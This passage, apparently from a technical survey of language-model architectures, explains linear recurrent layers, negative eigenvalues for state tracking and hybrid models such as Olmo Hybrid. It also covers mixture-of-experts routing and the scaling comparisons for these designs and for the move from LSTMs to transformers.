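Attention has to keep every earlier key and value because softmax weighs all the scores against one another. Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a simpler measure of similarity. In its plainest form, the weight of an earlier token s is just the dot product of its key with the current query:

o_t = Σ_{s≤t} v_s (k_sᵀ q_t) = (Σ_{s≤t} v_s k_sᵀ) q_t

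The query now stands outside the sum, so the layer can add up the products v_s k_sᵀ before it knows the query. Each product is a matrix, and the layer only has to store their running total:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

Suppose a text says that Ann has 3 coins, then that Ben has 7, and finally that Ann now has 5. Let Ann's key be (1, 0) and Ben's (0, 1), and let the values be the coin counts. The memory ends up as (8, 7), and a query for Ann returns 8, the sum of her old and new amounts.

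One remedy is to let old entries fade. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes Lightning Attention as multiplying the memory by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1 before each addition. With γ = 0.5, the memory in the example becomes (5.75, 3.5). Ann's entry is now closer to the correct value, but Ben's has needlessly halved. Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent layer, computes the factor from the current token, so a model can learn when to fade old entries. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), models with Mamba-2 layers had a much lower test loss than models with plain linear attention and came close to models with softmax attention.

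The delta rule corrects only the entry that has changed. The layer first reads what the memory holds for the new key, then writes the difference between that and the new value. For Ann it reads 3 and adds 2, which leaves the correct memory (5, 7). *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines this rule with decay in a layer called Gated DeltaNet:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and k_t has length one. The layer uses the current token to compute α_t, which sets how much of the whole memory the layer keeps, and β_t, which sets how completely the new value replaces the old one.

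Training can run in parallel because the new memory is a linear function of the old one. Each update changes the memory S to SM + U. Applying an update with M₁ and U₁, then one with M₂ and U₂, has the same effect as a single update with M = M₁M₂ and U = U₁M₂ + U₂. A program can therefore combine updates in pairs, round by round, without knowing the starting memory. Deep transformers can combine swaps in the same way. A conventional recurrent network can't use this shortcut because it applies a nonlinear function at every step. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so one linear recurrent layer can do more than a circuit of constant depth. In practice, training programs process the text in chunks, which suits the hardware better than combining updates in pairs.

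### How a negative eigenvalue swaps two cups

Whether a linear recurrent layer can track a state depends on the matrix that multiplies the old memory. Merrill and colleagues show this with two states and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. The memory starts as the row (1, 0), meaning that the ball is under the first cup. With α = 1 and v = 0, the layer only transforms its existing memory.

With β = 1, the matrix I − kkᵀ has the rows (½, ½) and (½, ½). It turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), so the state no longer records where the ball is. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and applying it again restores (1, 0).

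The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. According to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), the matrix I − βkkᵀ has one eigenvalue of 1 − β, and all the others are 1. Ordinary Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the part of the memory along k but cannot reverse its sign. Swapping two entries requires that reversal, because a swap changes the sign of their difference and leaves their sum unchanged. Replacing β with 2β lets the eigenvalue approach −1.

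The same method works with five cups. The key for swapping two of them has 1/√2 in one cup's place, −1/√2 in the other's and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrices in a different order can give a different result, as the game requires.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrent models with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity at finite precision. It also proves that models can recognize any regular language if each token's state-transition matrix is a product of several factors of the form I − βkkᵀ, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. Several factors may be necessary because each performs one swap, and a token that cycles three items requires two swaps.

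*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) explains why two earlier designs, S4 and Mamba, lack this ability. S4 transforms its state in the same way at every token, so it cannot flip a sign for a 1 and leave it alone for a 0, which is the simplest way to compute parity. Mamba, its successor, adapts the transformation to the token, but only with factors between 0 and 1, which never flip a sign. Allowing negative factors lets Mamba compute parity. It still cannot solve the five-cup game, because it multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and such multiplications give the same result in any order. Like the transformer, S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in TC0.

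### The price of a bounded memory

Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, holds 30 matrices of 192 × 96 numbers. At 16 bits per number, these take up 1.05 MiB, compared with 128 MiB for an attention layer with 8 key-value heads and 32,768 tokens. The recurrent layer saves memory by discarding information. At most 96 keys of 96 numbers each can be mutually perpendicular, so if the layer stores more entries than that, some overlap. If two keys have a dot product of 0.1, reading one entry also returns a tenth of the other.

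Better update rules reduce this interference, but no rule can fit an unlimited list into a limited memory. To return any requested item from a list of n random bits, a model has to store all n bits, because the request comes after the list. Merrill and colleagues use this argument to prove that recurrent models cannot solve recall at every length if their state grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Unlike the transformer's limit on state tracking, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

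Purely recurrent models also do badly on recall in practice. On RULER, a test of retrieving and combining information from long texts, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000. Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7, 90.0 and 85.0 at the same lengths. The two models trained on about the same number of tokens, but their data and training methods differed, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

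### Combining state tracking with recall

Merrill and colleagues prove that attention and Gated DeltaNet together can solve a problem that neither can solve alone. In this problem, which they call state-based recall, the input is a list of bits, five pointers to places in the list and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model has to give the bit that the first pointer refers to after all the swaps. Computer programs often require this, for example when they swap the values of variables and then use one of them to look up an item in a list.

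A hybrid can apply the swaps with Gated DeltaNet and then fetch the bit with attention, or fetch all five bits first and then swap them. One change of layer type is enough in either order. A fixed-depth transformer fails at the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a recurrent model fails once the list exceeds its memory. With enough blank tokens after the input, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, while transformers remain limited to TC0.

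Merrill and colleagues tested whether models learn this by training small four-layer models on short programs. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives the accuracy (%) of each model's best run on the hardest setting, with 128 updates, 128 bits or both.

| Model | State tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 20 | 50 | 50 |
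| Transformer | 23.0 | 96.5 | 54.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet, positive eigenvalues | 22.3 | 67.2 | 57.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 100 | 67.6 | 63.7 |
| Hybrid, positive eigenvalues | 36.3 | 100 | 57.0 |
| Hybrid, negative eigenvalues allowed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern fits the theory closely, and the recurrent models kept their accuracy on sequences twice as long as those in the state-tracking curriculum. The transformer's result is less clear, because it got only 51% right with four updates, while the six-layer transformers in an earlier section could follow about 23 rearrangements. It probably failed partly because training did not find a solution that its depth allows.

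### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid provides the largest closely matched comparison between a hybrid and a transformer. In the hybrid, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, and the fourth uses full attention. The baseline, Olmo 3 7B, uses sliding-window attention in place of the recurrent layers, so the comparison is between two alternatives to full attention that take less compute. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the baseline 6.8 billion, and they trained at about the same speed.

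During pretraining, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its final accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer. The two models use nearly the same compute per token, so these reductions correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 2.0. On six other benchmarks, the hybrid needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens. The loss is a better measure of general efficiency because MMLU covers only multiple-choice questions about academic subjects.

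The hybrid was not better at everything. The next table compares the models before and after mid-training, a further stage of training on selected data.

| Type of task | Olmo 3, before | Hybrid, before | Olmo 3, after | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
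| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid's lower code score before mid-training fits poorly with the theory, since programs are the main example of where state tracking should help. On LBPP, a separate coding test, the hybrid scored 2.9 and the transformer 6.3. After mid-training, the hybrid matched the transformer on LBPP and scored slightly higher on the main code tasks. But the team mid-trained the hybrid using the procedure for the larger Olmo 3 32B, which merges the results of two runs, and also doubled the batch size. These changes make the comparison before mid-training a better test of the architecture.

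A change of method also accounts for part of the hybrid's gain on long texts. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the hybrid was adapted to longer texts with a different method, which drops its positional encodings. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than Olmo 3 with either method.

The hybrid lost some of its advantages during post-training. After supervised training on long chains of thought, it was 5.6 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but 2.4 and 3.4 points behind on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. After a final stage of preference training, it scored 10.1 on the 2024 competition, compared with 23.5 for Olmo 3. The team had reused a recipe developed for Olmo 3 and expects better data and software to help.

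Small rounding errors can accumulate in a recurrent memory, and the hybrid's scores collapsed unless the researchers turned off a standard software optimization. Turning it off cut the hybrid's speed from 3,077 to 1,565 tokens per second on an eight-chip machine with a context of 4,000 tokens, below Olmo 3's 2,164. Storing the memory in 32-bit numbers largely restored the scores even with the optimization on, so the slowdown is probably avoidable.

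### Reading the scaling fits

Comparing the architectures only at 7 billion parameters cannot show whether the gain grows with scale, so Merrill and colleagues trained each one at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured the loss at five points between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, then fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results in two ways.

In the free fit, all five numbers can vary. The parameter exponent α is 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid, and the data exponent β is 0.213 for the transformer and 0.219 for the hybrid. These differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the test is too weak to show that the exponents are equal. The interval for the transformer's α runs from 0.14 to 0.34, which is wide enough to allow a difference that would matter at frontier scale.

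In the other fit, the researchers set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and let only E, A and B vary. The hybrid's data coefficient B is then 83.7 (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1), against 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). To make the data term equally small, the transformer needs

(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens. This is a constant factor by construction, because the fit does not allow the exponents to differ.

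The factor applies to only one of the formula's three terms. At 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid's lower B reduces the predicted loss by about 0.017 nats, and its slightly lower A reduces it by another 0.01. But its fitted irreducible loss E is 0.03 nats higher, which cancels both gains. The predicted loss is about 2.15 for both models, whereas the actual runs ended at 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. The intervals for E overlap, and Merrill and colleagues treat the difference as inconclusive. Still, the fit that gives the clearest evidence for a lower coefficient fails to predict the hybrid's observed advantage at 7 billion parameters.

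The claim that savings grow with model size comes from the free fit, which estimates how many tokens each model would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small-model experiments.

| Parameters | Transformer tokens (billions) | Hybrid tokens (billions) | Saving factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 | 587.1 | 1.32 | 0.67 to 4.02 |
| 3 billion | 90.0 | 57.2 | 1.57 | 1.11 to 2.50 |
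| 7 billion | 35.1 | 20.9 | 1.68 | 0.91 to 3.47 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 | 4.8 | 1.89 | 0.71 to 5.81 |

Among these sizes, only the interval at 3 billion parameters excludes a factor of 1 (no saving). The table also gives little evidence about scaling in the usual sense, because the target loss stays the same while the model grows. The last row is for a 70-billion-parameter transformer trained on 9 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number given by Chinchilla's ratio.

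A better test compares the models at their best size for each compute budget. At 10^22 FLOPs, the free fit predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats lower for the hybrid to 0.06 nats lower for the transformer. Interpolating between the predicted losses gives a compute multiplier of roughly 1.6 to 1.7 from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs, and about 1.9 at 10^23. The multiplier rises mainly because this fit gives the hybrid a lower E than the transformer, while the other fit gives it a higher one. The results therefore best support an efficiency gain of around 1.5 to 1.7 times, with no good evidence that the gain grows with compute.

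It is also unclear whether the gain comes from state tracking. The researchers compared models on the average number of bits needed per byte of benchmark answers, where lower is better. At one billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them, while the transformer scored 0.682. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers scored 0.698, so the type of recurrent layer matters. But allowing negative eigenvalues, which determined success on the synthetic state-tracking tests, made almost no difference on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory that greater expressive power lowers the coefficients.

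The proportion of attention layers mattered less than the choice of layer. At the same size, the hybrid scored 0.674 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 0.669 with three and 0.675 with seven. All three beat the transformer by more than they differed from one another.

### Kimi and Qwen adopt hybrids

Some developers of large models have moved to hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant, Kimi Delta Attention, and reported that its hybrid outperformed full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. The variant replaces the single decay factor α with a separate one for each dimension of the key (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026), so a layer can keep some kinds of information while forgetting others.

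According to Merrill and colleagues, none of these three uses negative eigenvalues, so they have the more efficient memory without the extension that makes state tracking possible. When the remaining attention layers make up a quarter of the model, they limit the cache saving to about a factor of four, as with sliding windows.

Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, has since used the design at a much larger scale. Kimi (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and names Kimi Delta Attention as one of its two main architectural changes. SemiAnalysis lists 69 layers of this type and 24 with full attention, close to the ratio in Olmo Hybrid. Moonshot says training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* attributes that figure to several changes together, including sparser experts and better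 data, so it can't be used as a compute multiplier for the recurrent layers. K3 does show that a developer was willing to build a very large model around them.

The design of recurrent layers is also still changing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the control of erasing and writing, both of which β controls in Gated DeltaNet. In a hybrid model with 31.6 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the new layer had a better average than both Kimi Delta Attention and Mamba-2 in every benchmark category.

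### MiniMax goes back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved from a hybrid model back to full attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the earlier model, which combined Lightning Attention with softmax attention. In the company's tests of such hybrids, every eighth layer used softmax attention. M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a blog post. Its small hybrids had performed as well as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which connects several pieces of information. The company developed a proxy measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the measure would still predict real performance in larger models. More reliable tests would have taken a great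 deal of compute.

The other reasons concerned software and hardware. Linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but many linear designs spend their time moving data, even during training. The state they carry between tokens is also sensitive to low numerical precision, a problem that Olmo Hybrid's developers also met. Existing systems for reusing the cache of a shared prompt and for speculative decoding did not work well with linear attention. MiniMax expected all these problems to be solvable.

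MiniMax published no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders cannot judge its size. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives detailed results for sliding windows instead. Replacing some full-attention layers with sliding windows lowered the score on one RULER task from 90 to 72 at 128,000 tokens, but scores at 32,000 tokens did not change. MiniMax made these hybrids by continuing to train a model that had started with full attention. According to the blog post, many of the attention patterns for retrieval had already formed by then, and further training could hardly change them.

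A hybrid trained with windowed attention from the start might do better. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that such models matched or surpassed full attention once each head could learn to give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax says its own problem was unrelated to this mechanism.

MiniMax's experience is a warning about small-scale benchmarks, but it isn't strong evidence against newer hybrids. Lightning Attention has a fixed decay, so it can't vary when it forgets, and it has no delta rule, so it can't replace a single entry. The tested arrangement also had half as much full attention as Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025) disputed the popular conclusion that MiniMax had declared efficient attention dead. The writer's team was building hybrids and had a stake in the question, but MiniMax's blog post supports the objection,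 since it says the company was still working on efficient attention.

In 2026 MiniMax changed course again, to sparse attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports the company's figures for one million tokens: 9.7 times faster prompt processing and 15.6 times faster generation. The company's M3 model uses the method, which MiniMax describes in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). Sparse attention selects from earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a fixed-size memory, so it avoids the recall limit of linear layers, but it does not add their ability to track a state.

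Qwen has also introduced a sparse attention method with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model listed in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). A hybrid model can keep its recurrent layers and use sparse attention in the layers that would otherwise have full attention.

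## Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward step, which holds most of a transformer's parameters, while sparse attention and recurrent layers change how a model uses earlier tokens. Each token uses only a few of the experts, so the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Researchers have disagreed about whether the resulting compute savings shrink or grow with scale.

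### How a router chooses experts

Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own weights. A router, usually a single learned matrix, multiplies the token's vector x and produces one score per expert. Softmax turns the scores into weights g_i(x), and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, write the output as

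h(x) = Σ g_i(x) f_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where f_i(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose that three experts have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If k is 2, the layer adds 0.67 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's and never runs the third. Each layer has its own router, so a token can go to expert 5 in one layer and expert 90 in the next.

Each expert is either in the top k or not, so the choice has no gradient. The router learns through the weights it gives the chosen experts' outputs. If an expert's output lowers the loss, training raises its weight, which also makes the layer more likely to choose it again. A few experts could end up with most of the tokens while the rest learn little, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. In the first layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so the choice is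 not learned.

Recent designs tend to use many small experts rather than a few large ones. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates why with the example of texts on three topics in three languages. A model that uses one expert per token needs nine experts, one for each combination of topic and language, while a model that uses two per token needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token, but Qwen3-235B-A22B has none, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

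### Total and active parameters

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an exact parameter count for an open model. It has 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 routed experts of about 10 million parameters and one shared expert of 20 million. The experts hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.75 billion parameters. Each token uses six routed experts and the shared expert in every layer, or 1.84 billion parameters across all 23 layers. The rest of the model adds 1.48 billion, bringing the active total to 3.31 billion, excluding the input embeddings, which need only a lookup.

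By the 2N rule, generating a token takes 6.6 billion FLOPs, compared with 63 billion for a dense model of the same total size. But every expert must be in memory, because any token might be routed to it. At 16 bits per number, the weights take up 63.5 GB, while a dense model with 3.31 billion parameters would need less than 7 GB. Larger models can be even sparser. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token and stores its experts as 4-bit numbers, as *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports.

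The saving in time depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. Different tokens choose different experts, and the chip has to read each chosen expert from memory. If N is the number of experts and the tokens choose at random, a batch of B tokens uses on average

N(1 − (1 − k/N)^B)

different experts per layer, a formula given in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025). The table applies it to the model above, with the H100's speed and bandwidth from the earlier section on generation. It ignores the KV cache and communication between chips.

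| Tokens per pass | Routed experts read per layer | Weights read (GB) | Speedup over a dense model of equal total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 41 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 100 | 50.0 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 128 | 62.6 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 128 | 62.6 | 5.1 |
| 6,300 | 128 | 62.6 | 9.4 |

When the batch is a single token, the model gets the full saving because the chip reads only the six experts that token uses. With 32 tokens, each token still uses six experts, but together they use 100, so the chip reads most of the model. The model still does less arithmetic than a dense one, but this saves little time because memory bandwidth limits the dense model too at this batch size. The full saving returns only when each expert receives about 295 tokens, which takes a batch of around 6,300 tokens.

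Real routing is less even than the formula assumes. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. Experts also often get too few tokens to keep a chip busy. In *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), most experts received fewer than 200 tokens from a batch of 821, while an Nvidia A100 needed roughly 256 to 512 per expert to run efficiently.

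Decoding time doesn't always rise in proportion to the amount of data read. *BASE* (2026) found that decoding time rose almost linearly with the number of experts fetched on three architectures. But *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that checking several drafted tokens for one user slowed the chip less than the extra experts would suggest, especially when the experts were small. The table may therefore overstate the loss for very small batches.

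### Clark's prediction of a fading advantage

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts per layer. Routing lowered the loss at every size they tried but helped larger models less. Based on their fitted slopes, using 32 experts lowered the loss about as much as multiplying the number of active parameters by 4.7 in the smallest model and by 2.3 in the largest.

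Their simplest formula for this pattern is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. A negative b means that more experts lower the loss, and a positive c means that this effect weakens as N grows. It disappears when log N = −b/c. For the best of three routing methods, they put that point at 937 billion active parameters. For the other two, it was 85 and 83 billion.

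These cutoffs are fragile. Clark and colleagues note that changing b by 0.01 could move one of them from 85 billion parameters to about 9 billion. They also trained a routed model with 7 billion active parameters, several times the size of any in the main experiment, and it still clearly beat its dense counterpart.

The formula also has no term for the amount of training text, because every model in the main experiment trained on 130 billion tokens. That is about 8,700 tokens per active parameter for the smallest model and 100 for the largest. At 937 billion parameters, the ratio would be 0.14, far below Chinchilla's 20. The fitted trend therefore mixes the effect of larger models with the effect of fewer training tokens per parameter. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for this token count and expected the cutoffs to rise with longer training.

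### Longer training and smaller experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let both training length and expert size vary. They define granularity, G, as the width of an ordinary feed-forward step divided by the width of one expert. At G = 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual width and each token uses eight of them, so the compute per token stays about the same apart from the router's own work. From more than 100 runs, they fitted

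L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is now the total number of parameters. Choosing N, D and G for each compute budget, they concluded that a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOPs, the multiplier exceeds 40. Both numbers are extrapolations, since their largest runs used only about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs.

They attribute the conflict with Clark and colleagues to training length. In their view, a mixture of experts needs more text before its advantage shows, so with a fixed token count, models above some size are too undertrained to benefit. However, their own formula doesn't reproduce this. With the published coefficients, the mixture's data term is smaller than the dense model's for any training text longer than about 1,300 tokens, and at 130 billion tokens the mixture has the lower loss at every size.

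Other results support the explanation better. When Clark and colleagues trained their smallest models on four times as much text, the dense model's loss fell by 0.05 and the 512-expert version's by 0.07. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the best mixture of experts for a given compute budget uses less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on more text. They estimate that it trains on 1.5 times as many tokens at 10^20 FLOPs and 1.8 times as many at 10^22. The fixed token count is the most likely reason for the predicted decline, although none of these studies repeated Clark's largest runs with more text.

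Expert size matters less to this disagreement, but it contributes to the growth of Krajewski's multiplier. The best granularity rises from 8 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to 64 at 6 × 10^24. If granularity stayed fixed, the published exponents would raise the multiplier by only about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute, but the multiplier needs about 15% to grow from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude. The exponents are rounded, so the exact share due to granularity is uncertain. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the widening gap to choosing model size, training length and granularity together at each compute budget.

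### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group define efficiency leverage as how many times more compute a dense model needs to match a mixture of experts. They trained more than 300 models, tuning the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget. The activation ratio, the share of experts that each token uses, had the largest effect on leverage. Leverage kept rising as the ratio fell to 0.8%, the lowest value they tested. It was highest at a granularity of about 12, which is about 24 by Krajewski's definition.

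Leverage also grew with compute when the design stayed the same. For an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, their fitted formula gives a leverage of about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOPs, 4.5 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22, a rise of 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. The best granularity hardly changed over the range they tested, so they attribute the growth to a power law in compute for a fixed design, not to re-optimizing the design at each scale. By the definitions used earlier, this growth is a change in scaling.

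A test of the prediction compared Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Each was trained on a trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta had the higher benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0. This supports a multiplier of about 7. But a single comparison can't show whether the multiplier grows, and training both models on the same number of tokens doesn't give either design its best training length.

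| | Training compute in the main experiments (FLOPs) | Reported multiplier | Explanation of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 10^19 to 10^21 | Falls with model size, to 1 at 83 to 937 billion active parameters | Routing helps larger models less, at a fixed token count |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 | 20 at 10^20, over 40 beyond 10^25 | Re-optimized training length and expert size |
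| Tian and colleagues | 10^18 to 3 × 10^20, plus one pair of larger models | Over 7 at 10^22 | A power law in compute for a fixed design |

The two optimistic studies report very different gains. Krajewski's models were sparser, but even at a similar activation ratio, Tian's formula gives a multiplier of only about 5.5 at 10^20 FLOPs, not 20. Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier study used the same training settings throughout. Its peak learning rate of 0.0002 is about a seventh of what Tian's rule recommends for a mixture of experts at 10^19 FLOPs. Poor tuning could have inflated the earlier study's multiplier if it hurt the dense models more than the mixture-of-experts models, so the lower estimate is safer.

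### Exponents in later work

Later scaling laws have not settled whether the exponent changes. Chen and colleagues, whose work on model growth was discussed earlier, list Krajewski's result among the changes that improve the exponent. In the 2026 formula by Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, the exponents for both parameters and data can vary with the number of experts. In their benchmark tests, sparse models outperformed dense models that had about three times as many active parameters.

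Zoubeirou a Mayaki's (2026) result in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* is closer to a constant gain. When he counts active parameters, his error bounds have the same exponents as those for dense networks, and routing adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of experts. These are worst-case guarantees, and he notes that specialized experts could do better in practice, so the bounds don't contradict Tian's measurements.

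Re-optimization also remains a possible source of growth. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that a poor division of compute between attention and experts raises the loss at a fixed budget, and criticizes earlier scaling laws for holding that division constant. Tian and colleagues found little effect as long as attention took 20% to 50% of the compute. If the 2026 paper's criticism is right, a comparison that fixes the division could give the wrong exponent for either design.

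### Depth and the KV cache

Adding experts does not add sequential steps. The experts in a layer run in parallel, so a token passes through the same number of layers with 8 experts as with 800, and the limits on state tracking in a single forward pass remain. Replacing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model that reaches the same loss can reduce depth. For example, Ling-mini-beta has 20 layers, while its dense counterpart has 28. Ling-mini-beta scored much lower on BBH (35.7 against 48.0) but higher on several other reasoning tests, so the difference in depth may not explain the BBH result. Looping over the experts, as described earlier, would add sequential steps.

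Routing does not change attention, so the KV cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Ling-mini-beta stores about 40 KiB per token, compared with 112 KiB for the dense model, but only because it has fewer layers and half as many key-value heads.

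## What earlier changes of architecture did to scaling

The best-studied change of architecture is the move after 2017 from the LSTM, then the usual recurrent network for language, to the transformer. In this case, models scaled better after developers removed recurrence. Experiments on small models suggest that the transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM keeps growing with scale, which makes this the clearest past candidate for a change in scaling. The size of the multiplier at today's scale is much less certain.

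### What an LSTM forgets

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads one token at a time and carries a vector c of fixed length from each token to the next. Its update is

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The vector g_t is the new content, and the gates f_t and i_t hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. The network computes all three from the current token and its own previous output, so the update is nonlinear, unlike that of modern linear recurrent layers.

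If a forget gate stays at 0.98, 13% of an entry remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. A gate closer to 1 preserves old entries for longer, but new entries then accumulate in the same few hundred numbers.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a context as well as transformers of the same size did, but they fell behind on later tokens. Larger transformers also improved more steeply with position in the context than smaller ones, which suggests that they made better use of the preceding text.

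The LSTM's weakness was therefore its limited access to earlier text. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer removed recurrence and added attention at the same time, so the transformer's better scaling doesn't show that recurrence itself is harmful. Olmo Hybrid improved on a transformer by bringing back recurrent layers and keeping some attention.

### A gap that widens with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a power law in compute to each design's best results. The "2017-style" transformer in the table has the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of that time.

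| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needs 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the compute used for a leading model in 2017, which was around 2 × 10^18 FLOPs on the trend they use. The exponents in the table imply that the multiplier more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted lines for the two architectures cross near 10^13 FLOPs, so a researcher who compared them on tiny models might have seen no reason to switch.

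The refinements since 2017 did far less. Measured separately, the four changes should combine to cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but the modern transformer needs only 1.33 times less compute than the 2017-style one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as constant because the two scaling exponents are so close. That is reasonable given small experiments, but a difference of 0.004, if real, would double the gain between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOPs.

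### Why Chinchilla's allocation is worth more at scale

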